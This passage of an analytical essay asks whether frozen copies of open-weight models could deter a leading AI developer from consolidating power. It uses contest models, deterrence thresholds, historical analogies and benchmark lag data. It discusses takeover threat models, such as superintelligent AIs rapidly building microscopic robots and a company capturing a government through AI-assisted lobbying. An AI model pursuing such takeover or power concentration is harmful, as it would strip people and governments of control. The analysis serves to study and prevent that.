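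They disagreed about what would happen next. Davidson expected the software explosion to slow down, after which followers would get AI about as good as the leader's and could catch up if the industrial build-up still had years to go. Kokotajlo thought the build-up would overlap with the software explosion, so that by the time the followers had comparable AI, the leader would have more than half of the world's useful production and could cut everyone else off.

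A takeover would involve both fast and slow steps. A company can run a new model in all its data centres soon after training it, and the model can start looking for security flaws the same day. It can also produce persuasive messages quickly, although elections and court cases still move at human speed. Chip factories, robots and weapons take much longer because somebody has to obtain the materials, then build and test them.

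Kokotajlo described one way even the physical steps might be fast. Huge numbers of superintelligent AIs could work out the theory of microscopic robots in advance, pay thousands of existing laboratories to run the necessary experiments, and build the robots within three months. He put the probability of this between 5 and 50 per cent, and Davidson agreed that it was above 5.

A more ordinary way to avoid the slow steps is to take over institutions that already have factories and armies. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo imagines a company gaining control of the American government through AI-assisted lobbying and activism, "and maybe some skullduggery", rather than fighting it. Davidson's reply is much weaker against this kind of takeover because the company wouldn't need to build anything first, though it would still need officials and soldiers to follow its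 orders.

### If the defenders have only a frozen copy

Davidson's reply also depends on the followers continuing to improve. Suppose the leader takes three years to build what it needs for a takeover. If a rival and a frozen copy both start six months behind, a rival that keeps pace will still be six months behind at the end, while the frozen copy will be three and a half years behind. The long build-up that makes Davidson less worried about rivals therefore makes a frozen copy less useful.

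The same problem affects attempts to copy the leader's products. Kokotajlo argued that people without advanced AI would take months or years to work out how a new machine was made, and that the leader would have replaced it by then. Followers with AI six months behind could do it faster, though perhaps not fast enough. A frozen copy would give its owners some help, but that help would not improve as the machines they were trying to understand became more advanced.

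A long enough lead would also leave other companies with less bargaining power. Davidson gave the example of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines needed to produce advanced chips. If the leading AI company offered poor terms, ASML could wait six months and work with the next-best developer. But if outsiders had only a frozen copy, ASML would have no next-best developer to wait for. Kokotajlo doubted that ASML could hold out in any case, because the leader could steal its data, buy the company or pay its suppliers to work for the leader instead.

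Even some sceptics of decisive leads assume that rivals will stay close behind. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that countries are less likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage than supporters of an AI race believe. It says that very advanced AI might well defeat rivals who had only today's models, but might not defeat rivals who were only slightly behind. People who had to rely on a frozen copy would eventually be in the same position as the rivals with only today's models.

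Governments could still restrain the leader. When Kokotajlo argues that even a small country could outgrow the world, he assumes that nobody attacks it or imposes a very strong trade embargo. *Against racing to AGI* considers it plausible that a well-resourced adversary could halt AI development at a particular data centre almost immediately. Governments could take such steps without using AI. A slow build-up would give them more time to notice and decide to act. Old models could help with some of the work, such as tracing chip shipments, but the threat that held the leader back would come from the governments.

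Kokotajlo now wants to prevent anyone from getting so far ahead. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes his proposal for about a decade of slower, more transparent development, with AI spread widely. His median estimate is that AI will take over all AI research and development by the end of 2028. If open releases stopped today, the newest copies would be about two years old by then, and the leader's fastest progress would just be starting.

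## The view that old copies count only above a threshold

Some tasks, such as reading handwritten digits, have a performance ceiling, while on others a better model always has an advantage. On the threshold view, resisting a dominant developer depends mostly on tasks with a ceiling. If so, an old copy that is good enough at those tasks stays useful as the developer's models improve, while a copy that falls short makes no difference.

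### Tasks with a ceiling and tasks without one

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) express this distinction mathematically in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. They ask what happens in the long run if one developer's effective compute always grows faster than another's.

Suppose a model trained with effective compute C scores P(C), where P is smooth and never decreases as C grows. After t years the leader has bᵗC₀ of effective compute and the weaker developer has aᵗC₀, where C₀ is their shared starting point and b > a > 1. Fogelson and colleagues call a measure "meek" if the gap P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) shrinks to zero over time for every choice of a, b and C₀. The name comes from the biblical promise that the meek will inherit the earth. If the gap doesn't shrink to zero, the measure is "mighty".

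Their main result is that every bounded measure, meaning one whose scores have an upper limit, is meek. Both developers approach the same limit, so the leader's advantage eventually shrinks toward zero. Given a mild condition on how steadily the measure grows, an unbounded measure is mighty unless it grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Log log C rises as much when compute goes from a million to a trillion as when it goes from a trillion to a trillion trillion. Few useful measures are likely to improve that slowly. For example, a measure that rises by a fixed amount whenever compute doubles is mighty.

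Two models can be close on a bounded measure, such as success rate, and far apart on an unbounded one, such as the length of task they can finish. Suppose a task consists of separate steps that must all succeed. The leader's model fails on 0.1 per cent of steps and the weaker model on 1 per cent. On a ten-step task, the leader's model succeeds 99 per cent of the time and the weaker one 90 per cent. If both become ten times as reliable, their success rates rise to 99.9 and 99 per cent, so the gap shrinks from about 9 points to about 1. But the gap in the longest task each can finish half the time grows from about 620 steps to about 6,200.

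Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with two software engineers. One checks an AI's code every few hours and cares only whether each piece works, so a cheap model will eventually do almost as well as the best one. The other wants to leave the AI working alone for as long as possible, and will always gain from a better model. Chess strength can also be measured both ways. Any budget smartphone can now beat a world champion, so a stronger engine gains almost nothing against people, but engines might keep improving against each other for a very long time.

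A frozen copy does worse than this result suggests, because the weaker developer in the paper keeps training better models on a fixed budget, while a frozen copy stays at P(C₀). On a bounded measure, the gap therefore settles at the distance between the copy and the ceiling. The leader can eventually get at most 2 points ahead of a copy that does a task correctly 98 per cent of the time, but 40 points ahead of one that manages only 60 per cent. On an unbounded measure, the gap grows without limit. The threshold view is right only if the tasks that matter have ceilings and the last open models came close to them.

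Even a 2-point gap in accuracy can matter, because a model that is right 98 per cent of the time makes twenty times as many mistakes as one that is right 99.9 per cent of the time. A tax office that handles millions of returns would notice the difference, though a newspaper that translates a few documents a day might not. Most AI tests are also marked out of 100, so a closing gap on one is weak evidence that the weaker model is catching up in ways that matter.

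Some rewards go entirely to whoever is ahead. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a government contract that goes to the best-performing model. Even if every model approaches the same ceiling, the leader's will always be slightly closer to it and so will win. The paper's definitions don't cover such cases, because the reward depends on both sides' abilities at once. But many contests involve luck, so the weaker side sometimes wins.

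### The weaker side's chance of winning

Economists use contest success functions to describe how each side's chance of winning depends on the strength of both. In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, Hirshleifer (1989) compared two versions that he thought could apply to wars, elections, strikes and lawsuits.

In the ratio form, only relative strength matters. If the weaker side has r times the strength of the stronger side, it wins with probability rᵐ / (rᵐ + 1), where m determines how much an advantage counts. A side with a tenth of its opponent's strength wins about 9 per cent of the time if m = 1, but only 0.1 per cent of the time if m = 3. Strength here means everything a side brings to the contest, so people with an old model could make up for some of its weakness with more staff or computers.

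In the difference form, the weaker side wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(kd)), where d is the gap in strength and k determines how much the gap counts. With k = 0.04, a side with 50 units of strength has a 12 per cent chance of beating a side with 100. If both sides double their strength, the gap also doubles and the chance falls to 2 per cent, whereas in the ratio form doubling both sides leaves the chance unchanged.

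Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited open battlefields where both sides know everything and weapons never lose their effect, while the difference form suited struggles with hiding places and poor information, where the stronger side gets tired or distracted. A side that commits nothing loses everything in the ratio form but keeps a small chance of winning, or a small share of the prize, in the difference form.

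Chess ratings use the difference form. A player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9 per cent, counting a draw as half a win, whether the ratings are 1,200 and 1,600 or 2,400 and 2,800. Fogelson and colleagues point out that a rating is the logarithm of a player's underlying strength. A 400-point gap means a tenfold difference in strength, so the same contest fits the ratio form with m = 1 if one measures strength directly.

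Suppose a frozen copy starts level with the leader's model in a contest decided by the quality of each side's AI, and the leader's model then gains 200 rating points a year. The copy's expected score falls from 50 per cent to 24 per cent after one year, 9 per cent after two, 3 per cent after three and 1 per cent after four. The score falls steadily, but there is no particular year in which the copy goes from useful to useless.

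Neither formula has a natural threshold, because both give smooth curves. The nearest thing to one is the point where the curve is steepest. In the difference form, this is where the two sides are equal. In the ratio form with m = 3, it is where the weaker side has 79 per cent of its opponent's strength and wins a third of the time. The ratio curve turns into a step only as m becomes infinitely large. Hirshleifer notes that standard equations of military combat work this way, so the larger force, adjusted for fighting effectiveness, is certain to win. But that step is also at equality, so it would support the view that old copies become irrelevant, since their holders would gain nothing from being close behind.

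### Where a threshold does arise

A threshold appears when a consolidator decides whether to act. Suppose it gains 100 if it succeeds, loses 1,000 if it fails, and gets 0 if it does nothing. If resistance succeeds with probability p, the expected value of trying is 100(1 − p) − 1,000p, or 100 − 1,100p. This is negative when p is above 9.1 per cent, so a consolidator that cares only about expected value would act if p were 9 per cent but not if it were 10 per cent.

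More generally, if success is worth G and failure costs L, the consolidator holds back when p is above G / (G + L). In the ratio form, the defenders need a relative strength above (G / L)^(1/m). The table shows how much this threshold varies when success is worth 100.

| Cost of failure | Chance of successful resistance needed | Relative strength needed if m = 1 | Relative strength needed if m = 3 |
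|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 33% | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 9.1% | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.01 | 0.22 |

People who would almost certainly lose to a consolidator can still deter it if failure would do it enough harm. Buterin relied on a high probability of partial failure to deter an attack, but the calculation suggests that even a low probability could deter an AI, company or government with a lot to lose.

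But the threshold in the table is relative to the leader, so a frozen copy that clears it today will fall below it as the leader improves. Suppose the defenders start with 0.9 times the leader's strength, which then doubles every year. With a failure cost of 1,000, the defenders fall below the threshold after a little over three years if m = 1, and in under a year if m = 3. Raising the failure cost tenfold gives them about three more years if m = 1 and about one more year if m = 3. These times are probably too short if strength means effective compute, because ability grows more slowly than compute.

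The threshold stays fixed only if successful resistance depends on a task for which some fixed level of capability is enough. For example, a consolidator might threaten to stop supplying a country with AI unless the government accepts its terms. If an old model can keep pensions, hospitals and tax collection running, the threat fails, and it will still fail when the leader's model is ten times better. But if the old model makes so many mistakes that pensions stop, the government may have to give in, and having the model will have made little difference. This kind of threat is the best case for the threshold view. The view is much weaker when the consolidator can attack the pension system, because the old model then also has to help keep out a stronger opponent.

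A consolidator might also avoid the large loss by moving in small steps. It might gain 5 by taking over one ministry's software and lose only 5 if somebody objected, so resistance would need a 50 per cent chance of success to deter it. Fear of a rival would also make it bolder. If it expected to lose 200 by doing nothing, because someone else would seize control first, it would go ahead unless resistance had at least a 27 per cent chance of success. The consolidator acts on its own estimate of that chance, which could be too high or too low.

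Having many separate holders could raise the chance that at least one of them stops a takeover. If twenty groups each had an independent 0.5 per cent chance, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 9.5 per cent, which is just enough in the original example. But the chances are not independent if the groups all use the same old model, since a trick that fools one copy will probably fool the rest.

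The people resisting also have a threshold. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, a prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The side that values it more spends about 66 on the contest, and the other side's best response is to spend nothing and accept about 7 per cent of the prize. As one side commits more, the other at first spends more too, but at a certain point it gives up completely. A consolidator could therefore win by making resistance look pointless. Old models might delay this by reducing the resources needed to resist. People defending their own country may also value it more than the consolidator does, and so be less likely to give up.

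### The comparison with small nuclear arsenals

Nuclear strategists call their version of the threshold view minimum deterrence. It holds that a small arsenal can protect a country against a much larger one. Nalebuff (1988), in *Minimal Nuclear Deterrence*, asked how few weapons a country needs to keep the balance of power stable. Forsyth, Saltzman and Schaub (2010), in *Minimum Deterrence and its Critics*, proposed 311 for the United States, carried by 100 land-based missiles, 192 submarine-launched missiles and 19 bombers. They argued that the prospect of losing even one city makes leaders cautious, so extra warheads soon add little. If a surprise attack destroyed half of the 311, the country would still have more than 150 left to strike back with. In theory, they wrote, two weapons would be enough if an enemy knew it couldn't destroy both.

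This fits the deterrence calculation well. If an attacker values defeating a rival at 100 and losing a city at -100,000, any chance of retaliation above 0.1 per cent is enough to deter an attack. The damage from one warhead also doesn't depend on how advanced the enemy's warheads are.

The historical evidence is less clear. India and Pakistan fought in Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, and the war stayed small. Optimists credit the weapons, while pessimists think both countries were lucky. Forsyth and colleagues say the truth may lie in between and call the war a close call. Critics of their proposal also objected that a smaller arsenal covers fewer targets and would make it harder for the United States to protect its allies. A country with few weapons also needs to know how much damage its enemy would find unacceptable, and that level can change.

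The comparison between a small nuclear arsenal and old AI models fails in important ways. A leading developer can use its own copy of an open-weight model to find and patch weaknesses in its software before it does anything provocative. Cities can't be protected from hydrogen bombs in the same way. Missile defence is the closest equivalent, and China has been modernising its small arsenal partly because its leaders worry that American missile defence and precision weapons could leave them unable to retaliate. Even a minimum deterrent needs upkeep, which a frozen copy of a model doesn't get.

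Dispersed holders also can't make a joint threat. A government with nuclear weapons can say what would make it retaliate, and promise not to if the enemy holds back. If a hundred thousand people have copies of a model, nobody can speak for them. A consolidator wouldn't know what they wanted or whether they would act, and it couldn't make itself safe by backing down, because some of them might attack anyway. A state that held the weights could make a credible threat, but much of its credibility would come from its army, courts and trade.

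The effects of old models are also much less obvious than those of nuclear weapons. Forsyth and colleagues think deterrence works partly because everyone understands what a nuclear war would do. No one understands as well what thousands of people with an old model could do to a consolidator. The consolidator might underestimate them and attack, and then the old models would have failed to deter it even if they later helped to defeat it.

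### What wars between unequal sides show

The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft examined 197 wars between 1800 and 1998 in which one side was far stronger, and found that the weak side won nearly 30 per cent of them (*How the Weak Win Wars*, 2001). He measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the strong side's figure because strong states have commitments elsewhere. He included a war if the halved figure was still at least five times the weak side's. *Obstacles to enduring peace in asymmetric conflicts* (2007) gives his figures by half-century, with the weak side's share of wins rising from 12 per cent in 1800–49 to 21 per cent, 35 per cent and then 51 per cent in 1950–99.

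Before the halving, the strong sides had at least ten times the power of the weak ones. The ratio form with m = 1 gives a side that weak at most a 9 per cent chance of winning. For that chance to reach 30 per cent, m would have to be below 0.4, which would make population and troops matter far less. No positive value of m can give the weaker side more than half of the victories, but weaker sides did win more than half after 1950, so population and troops can't be the whole explanation.

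Arreguín-Toft thinks that strategy explains much of the difference. A strong side can take a direct approach by attacking the enemy's forces, or an indirect one by trying to break the enemy's will, for example by attacking civilians. A weak side can defend itself directly in open battle or indirectly through guerrilla war. The strong side won 76 per cent of the time when both sides took the same approach, but the weak side won 63 per cent of the time when their approaches differed. Wars in which the approaches differed also lasted longer, at 4.9 years on average, against 2.7, and he argues that delay turns the public or rival elites in the stronger country against the war. In Vietnam, the United States and its allies had about 53 times North Vietnam's power by his measure. By his account, they had defeated the North militarily by 1969 but left four years later because American public opinion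 had turned against the war.

Like guerrillas, people with old models would do better to avoid contests that the leader's AI is bound to win. They could use an old model to organise a strike, keep a banned newspaper running or help officials work without the leader's service, rather than try to out-hack the leader. Each would make control slower and more expensive. But guerrillas need a safe place to hide and a population that supports them. Russia defeated the Murids, Muslim fighters in the Caucasus, in 1859 after cutting down the forests that had protected them. A consolidator could similarly seize the data centres where large open models run.

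The percentages make the evidence for the effect of strategy look stronger than it is. The list of cases at the end of the article has only 22 wars in which the two sides used opposite approaches, and the weak side won 14 of them. Half of those victories came after 1950, when other things had also changed. Arreguín-Toft also records stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the strong side, which raises the weak side's total. The coding is sometimes a matter of judgement. For example, a footnote describes the American war in Vietnam as a case of opposite approaches, but the list gives it as a case of the same approach.

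Arreguín-Toft acknowledges that the figures show only a correlation. Souva (2007), reviewing his later book in *Arreguín-Toft, Ivan. How the Weak Win Wars*, adds that countries don't choose strategies at random. Geography, technology and the type of government affect the choice and could also affect who wins. The figures also exclude weak groups that surrendered without a fight, so the true success rate of weak sides facing a strong one is probably lower than 30 per cent.

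Technology is the biggest gap in the comparison with AI, because population and troop numbers don't measure it. Souva cites historical research showing that British, French, German and Austrian arms makers sold weapons around the world, even to countries on poor terms with their own governments. Weak sides may therefore have won partly because they could keep buying modern weapons. People with only a frozen copy would have no such supply. A consolidator might also be more patient than the democracies and empires in the data, especially if it fought with machines and didn't answer to voters.

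### Capabilities that criminals could use too

One way to make failure worse for the consolidator is to be able to hurt it badly. Some destructive abilities might have a fixed threshold. Fogelson and colleagues note that for some dangerous capabilities, a model can do most of the potential harm once it reaches a certain level, and further improvement adds little. On this view, an old open model that had reached that level would remain a deterrent however far the leader advanced. Fogelson and colleagues caution that other factors, such as the number of targets an attacker can reach or the ability to adapt to active defenders, may have no ceiling or may depend on who is ahead.

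The obvious objection is that any ability that deters a consolidator is also available to criminals and terrorists. Deterrence works on someone with a lot to lose, but not on a person who wants to cause harm and doesn't care about the consequences. If a million people had such a model and each had a one-in-a-million chance of using it for an attack in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year would be 63 per cent. The public would face that risk every year, whether or not a consolidator ever appeared.

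Developers and governments have the strongest reasons to withhold the models that can do the most damage, so copies above the threshold are less likely to exist. The last open release might fall below the threshold because people recognised the danger.

Defensive uses are less open to this objection. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin prefers defences that "armor the sheep" to ones that hunt down all the wolves. He points out that hunting the wolves requires a central power with a universal surveillance system, which a powerful AI could take over and use to attack. An old model that keeps a pension system running gives a criminal little help. It makes the consolidator's plan more likely to fail, but does little to worsen the consequences of failure for the consolidator. Those would have to come mainly from other sources, such as prosecution, lost trade or the armed forces of other countries.

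## How far open models trail, and how fast a frozen one falls behind

Whether old open-weight models can constrain a dominant developer depends partly on how far the last open model trails the leader when releases stop and how quickly the leader improves afterward. Estimates of the current lag range from about two to ten months, mostly because researchers define catching up differently and use different tests.

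### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model trailed the best model overall by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. To measure the lag, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on its index each day and found the last date on which the best model in existence was not significantly better. The best open model scored an average of 8 points below the best closed one, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11. For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI had found a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points.

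"Not significantly better" is a generous standard for open models. Index scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open model as matching a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When it instead required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the lag rose from four months to six.

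*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a simpler rule and a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It defines a model's lag as the number of days between the first day a public closed model had scored as high and the day the open model's weights became public. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model of 2024, was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek's R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. These figures measure the lag only on release day, whereas Epoch AI's average includes the weeks between releases, when the best open model is getting older.

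A third method compares the length of the tasks that models can finish. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits trends to METR's data and puts open models 4.4 months behind closed ones. The task length that closed models can handle doubles about every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open model can. For open models, task length has been doubling every 3.9 months, so they would eventually catch up if both trends continued.

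The measured lag can double depending on the rule used, even for the same two models. Raschka's figure of 130 days for R1 is counted from the release of OpenAI's o1-preview. But *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) averaged several reasoning tests and found that R1 still scored 12.1 points below o1-preview. An updated R1 closed that gap in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview came out.

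Cloutier and colleagues divide recent AI history into three eras and report that open models caught up with each era's first closed model in about half the time they took in the previous era. In the current era, Kimi K2.6 overtook Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Three eras are weak evidence for a trend, and another open model, GLM-5.2, took six months to pass OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The leaders also already have better models by the time an open model catches up with an era's first one. The shorter catch-up times are therefore better evidence for new methods spreading faster than for open models closing in on the leader.

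Many people who hold open weights are further behind than any of these figures suggest, because they can't run the largest models. On Artificial Analysis's main index, Mozilla found that the best open model was only three points behind the best closed one. The best open model that fits on one server was ten points behind, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip was 23 points behind.

### Public and private tests

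The largest estimates of the lag come from tests whose questions developers can't see. The analysis that put R1 4.3 months behind o1-preview covers nine public and eight private benchmarks. It measures the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing the same, usually at every 5 percentage points. Open models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. On both, the lag was shortest around R1's release in January 2025 and has grown since.

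The most likely explanation is that developers of open models train harder for public tests, using either the questions themselves or close imitations. Epoch AI says its own figure may be too low for this reason. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) reports many such complaints about one of Alibaba's Qwen models. In February, Lambert estimated the lag at about six months and expected it to stay between six and nine months.

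Private tests can also exaggerate the lag. To protect their questions, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose set-ups sometimes make a model perform worse. Some private tests are also not completely private. OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, which could have helped its closed models reach high scores early. The true lag on unfamiliar problems may therefore be somewhat less than eight to ten months. But the analysis speculates that open models trail by even more in real work, because large closed developers have more varied data and more business customers to learn from.

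A comparison that Amazon (2026) published with its open model Ergo shows how much the choice of test matters. On DeepSWE, a public programming test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3. On programming tasks that Amazon took from its own businesses and kept out of its training data, K3.1 Pro scored 58.6 and Opus 5.5 scored 85.3. Amazon has an interest in this second test, since Ergo beats every other open model on it, but that wouldn't explain why a competitor's closed model beats Ergo by 20 points.

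The private tests are probably the better guide to whether an old model could cope with a consolidator, because a consolidator wouldn't confine itself to problems that resemble last year's benchmarks.

### What unreleased models do to the figures

All these estimates compare open models with closed models that the public can use. Epoch AI's table includes Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, for example, but marks it as unreleased and gives it no score. Raschka notes that companies' private models may have reached the scores he uses before their public models did.

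Cloutier and colleagues give two examples that suggest how much time this could add. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later. They assume that Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before it released Fable, the public counterpart.

On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the release of Claude Fable 5.1, the first public model to score as high. If Anthropic had Fable 5.1 for 114 days before releasing it, K3.1 Pro was almost seven months behind what Anthropic could use privately. If the delay was as long as GPT-4's, the gap was more than ten months. The delay may have been much shorter, since Fable 5.1 was an update to an existing model.

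The measured lag could shrink while the real one grew. If the leader stopped releasing models but kept improving them in secret, open models would catch up with its last public release, and every estimate described here would fall towards zero. A consolidator might have good reasons to do this, so a short measured lag is weak evidence that its lead is small.

### How a frozen copy ages

Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because its score had not changed in those 29 days. It scored 337 on the index Raschka uses, while the new leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

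Moonshot's open model Kimi K2 scored 140.6 on Epoch AI's index when it came out in July 2025. Grok 4, a leading closed model that xAI had released three days earlier, scored 147.4, about 7 points higher. By late April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had reached 159.4, 19 points above the original K2. Moonshot had replaced K2 several times by then, and its newest open model, K2.6, was only 8 points behind. The gap almost tripled in nine months for anyone who kept the original K2, but stayed about the same for anyone who switched to each new release.

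The same index can be used for a rough forecast of how far K2.6 would have fallen behind if nobody had replaced or improved it. The top closed-model score rose about 12 points in the year to April 2026, from 147.3 (OpenAI's o3) to 159.4 (GPT-5.5 Pro). At that pace, K2.6 would be about 20 points behind by April 2027. If the leader moved three times as fast, the gap would be about 44 points.

GPT-5.5 Pro is 33 points ahead of the original GPT-4 from March 2023. K2.6 would fall that far behind the leader in a little over two years at last year's pace, or in less than nine months if the leader improved three times as fast. A leader that used AI to speed up its own research could therefore make the last open model as outdated as GPT-4 is now before the people who have it had finished building things with it.

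Dividing the 8-point gap by the four-month lag overstates the leader's pace. It gives 24 points a year, twice the actual gain, because Epoch AI measures the gap and the lag differently. The gap is the difference between best-estimate scores, but the lag ends as soon as the open model might plausibly be level.

The forecast is approximate. K2.6's true score could be from 148 to 159, and GPT-5.5 Pro's from 156 to 167, so the starting gap could be much larger or smaller than 8 points. A point on the index also has no fixed practical meaning.

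Mozilla puts the task-length limit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and an open model with the average lag would manage about 7. If the leader's limit kept doubling every 5.5 months, it would reach about 54 hours after a year. A frozen open model would still be at 7 hours, so the leader's limit would be almost eight times as long, up from 1.74 times.

Amazon's results show that a model can fall behind faster on some measures than on others. The table compares GPT-5.5, which was close to the top of Epoch AI's index in April 2026, with Claude Fable 5.2, the public leader in December. GPT-5.5 is a closed model, but its scores suggest how an equally good open model would have compared if nobody had improved it.

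| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Professional work (GDPval-AA) | 83.3 | 84.4 |
| Programming, public test (DeepSWE) | 69.2 | 75.2 |
| Programming, Amazon's private test | 55.3 | 78.7 |
| Scientific computing (Terminal-Bench Science) | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Very long tasks, Amazon's private test | 7.3 | 72.6 |

On the test of professional work, GPT-5.5 is still almost level with the leader more than seven months later. On very long tasks, it has gone from the best model available to almost useless. This fits the distinction between tasks with a ceiling and tasks without one, although the difference is partly due to how the tests are designed. Cloutier and colleagues point out that people design new benchmarks to separate the models of the day. Older models are therefore likely to do badly on a new test, while good models may all score about the same on an older one.

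A consolidator's opponents would need AI both to keep an office running and to carry out projects that would take a skilled person a week. An old model might be able to do the first but not the second, while the consolidator could run thousands of such projects at once.

### What could stop the supply of new models

Open-weight releases would end only if several companies stopped publishing them. Amazon's comparison includes current open-weight models from Chinese, French and American developers, but the Chinese models are closest to the frontier. On Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind in December 2026, while Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Without the Chinese models, the lag would be about six months instead of three.

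Chip restrictions are the most immediate threat to Chinese releases. Chinese companies have been able to use advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times. Even though releases would continue, a model that was 64 days behind when it came out would be about 14 months behind by the time its successor arrived, unless another developer filled the gap.

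American companies and officials are also trying to prevent distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. White House officials say Moonshot used distillation to copy the abilities of Anthropic's most powerful model when it made Kimi K3, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Trump under Pressure from All Sides over Chinese AI Surge* (2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes how Anthropic reported industrial-scale distillation attempts in October 2026 and introduced new defences. For example, users can no longer edit the history of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning.

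Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the open models' progress depends on distillation. Lambert thinks it probably accounts for a large part, but matters less now that models learn more from practising tasks than from imitating a teacher model. If he is right, better defences against distillation would slow the open developers without stopping them.

Developers could also choose not to release the weights of their best models. In *Open weights are quietly closing up*, Alderson pointed out that Meta had not published the weights of its Muse Spark models and that Alibaba was releasing some models only through its own service. He worried that rising costs would leave only a handful of companies able to train strong models, and that China might merge its laboratories into one or two. He thought most of the best open families could be closed within a year.

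The trend has since partly reversed. Meta returned to open weights in August, and Amazon's comparison includes a model called Muse Spark Open. Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December, saying that customers wanted to run models on their own hardware and adapt them with their own data. Amazon also sells computing power to people who run AI models, so it can profit from a model it gives away. But Alderson's basic point still holds, because companies that publish weights for commercial reasons can stop when it no longer suits their business.

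### The ban that Washington considered

The US government has come close to restricting Chinese models several times. In June 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that a panel of officials had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Listing an AI laboratory would effectively block Americans from using its technology without a licence, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026).

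The idea of banning Chinese models returned in July after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) notes that an outright ban might be nearly impossible to enforce because anyone can download the weights. Dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft, urged the government not to restrict open models. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that his company had "never advocated for a ban" (*Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models*, 2026), but he called for mandatory safety tests before the release of any model, open or closed. Such tests could also limit the supply of open models, since a model that failed would presumably not be released.

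Washington decided against a ban, as Mozilla's report notes. In August the White House planned to exempt lower-cost open models from its voluntary review of advanced AI, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Zhou writes that by mid-October the government had not put the developers of Chinese open models on the Entity List over distillation.

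In November officials were discussing a milder measure. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) describes a plan to make American companies say on their websites which Chinese models they use. It would apply, for instance, to Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. The plan is meant to discourage companies from relying on Chinese AI without angering industry or Beijing. It is unclear whether it will go ahead.

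Most of these measures target American use of Chinese models, so Moonshot could keep publishing weights for everyone else, though losing American customers might make publishing less worthwhile. The supply would be in greater danger if developers' own governments banned publishing, since a developer can't ignore such a ban as easily as a user can ignore a ban on downloads.

### How quickly people abandon old models

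If people kept using old open models after better ones came out, that would be evidence the old ones were good enough for their work, but download counts are not a reliable measure of such use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025, and found a disproportionate number for models from before 2023. It attributed these to outdated software that fetches the models automatically. The developers of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, have automated tests that repeatedly download a small early Meta model that hardly anyone uses.

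To remove such downloads, Longpre and colleagues count only those made within a year of a model's creation, arguing that a better or more efficient version usually appears well before the year is over. This is a reasonable measure of popularity, but it also excludes any real users of older models. Download counts miss many of those users anyway. A hospital that downloaded a model once in 2024 and has run it every day since would count as a single download.

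A download also doesn't mean that anyone used the model. R1 was the most downloaded of the models created between August 2024 and August 2025, with 2.8 per cent of the total, but Cloutier and colleagues write that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". This is surely an exaggeration, but many people probably downloaded R1 out of curiosity.

Figures from the routing service OpenRouter measure actual use. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten models that processed the most text there in August 2026 had open weights. Users can also change models quickly. DeepSeek's models overtook Google's on 3 August, after Google's had received the most requests for 51 weeks. But Longpre and colleagues warn that OpenRouter has a limited range of models and users. Its customers can switch models easily, so they probably abandon old ones sooner than an organisation that has built a system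 around a particular model.

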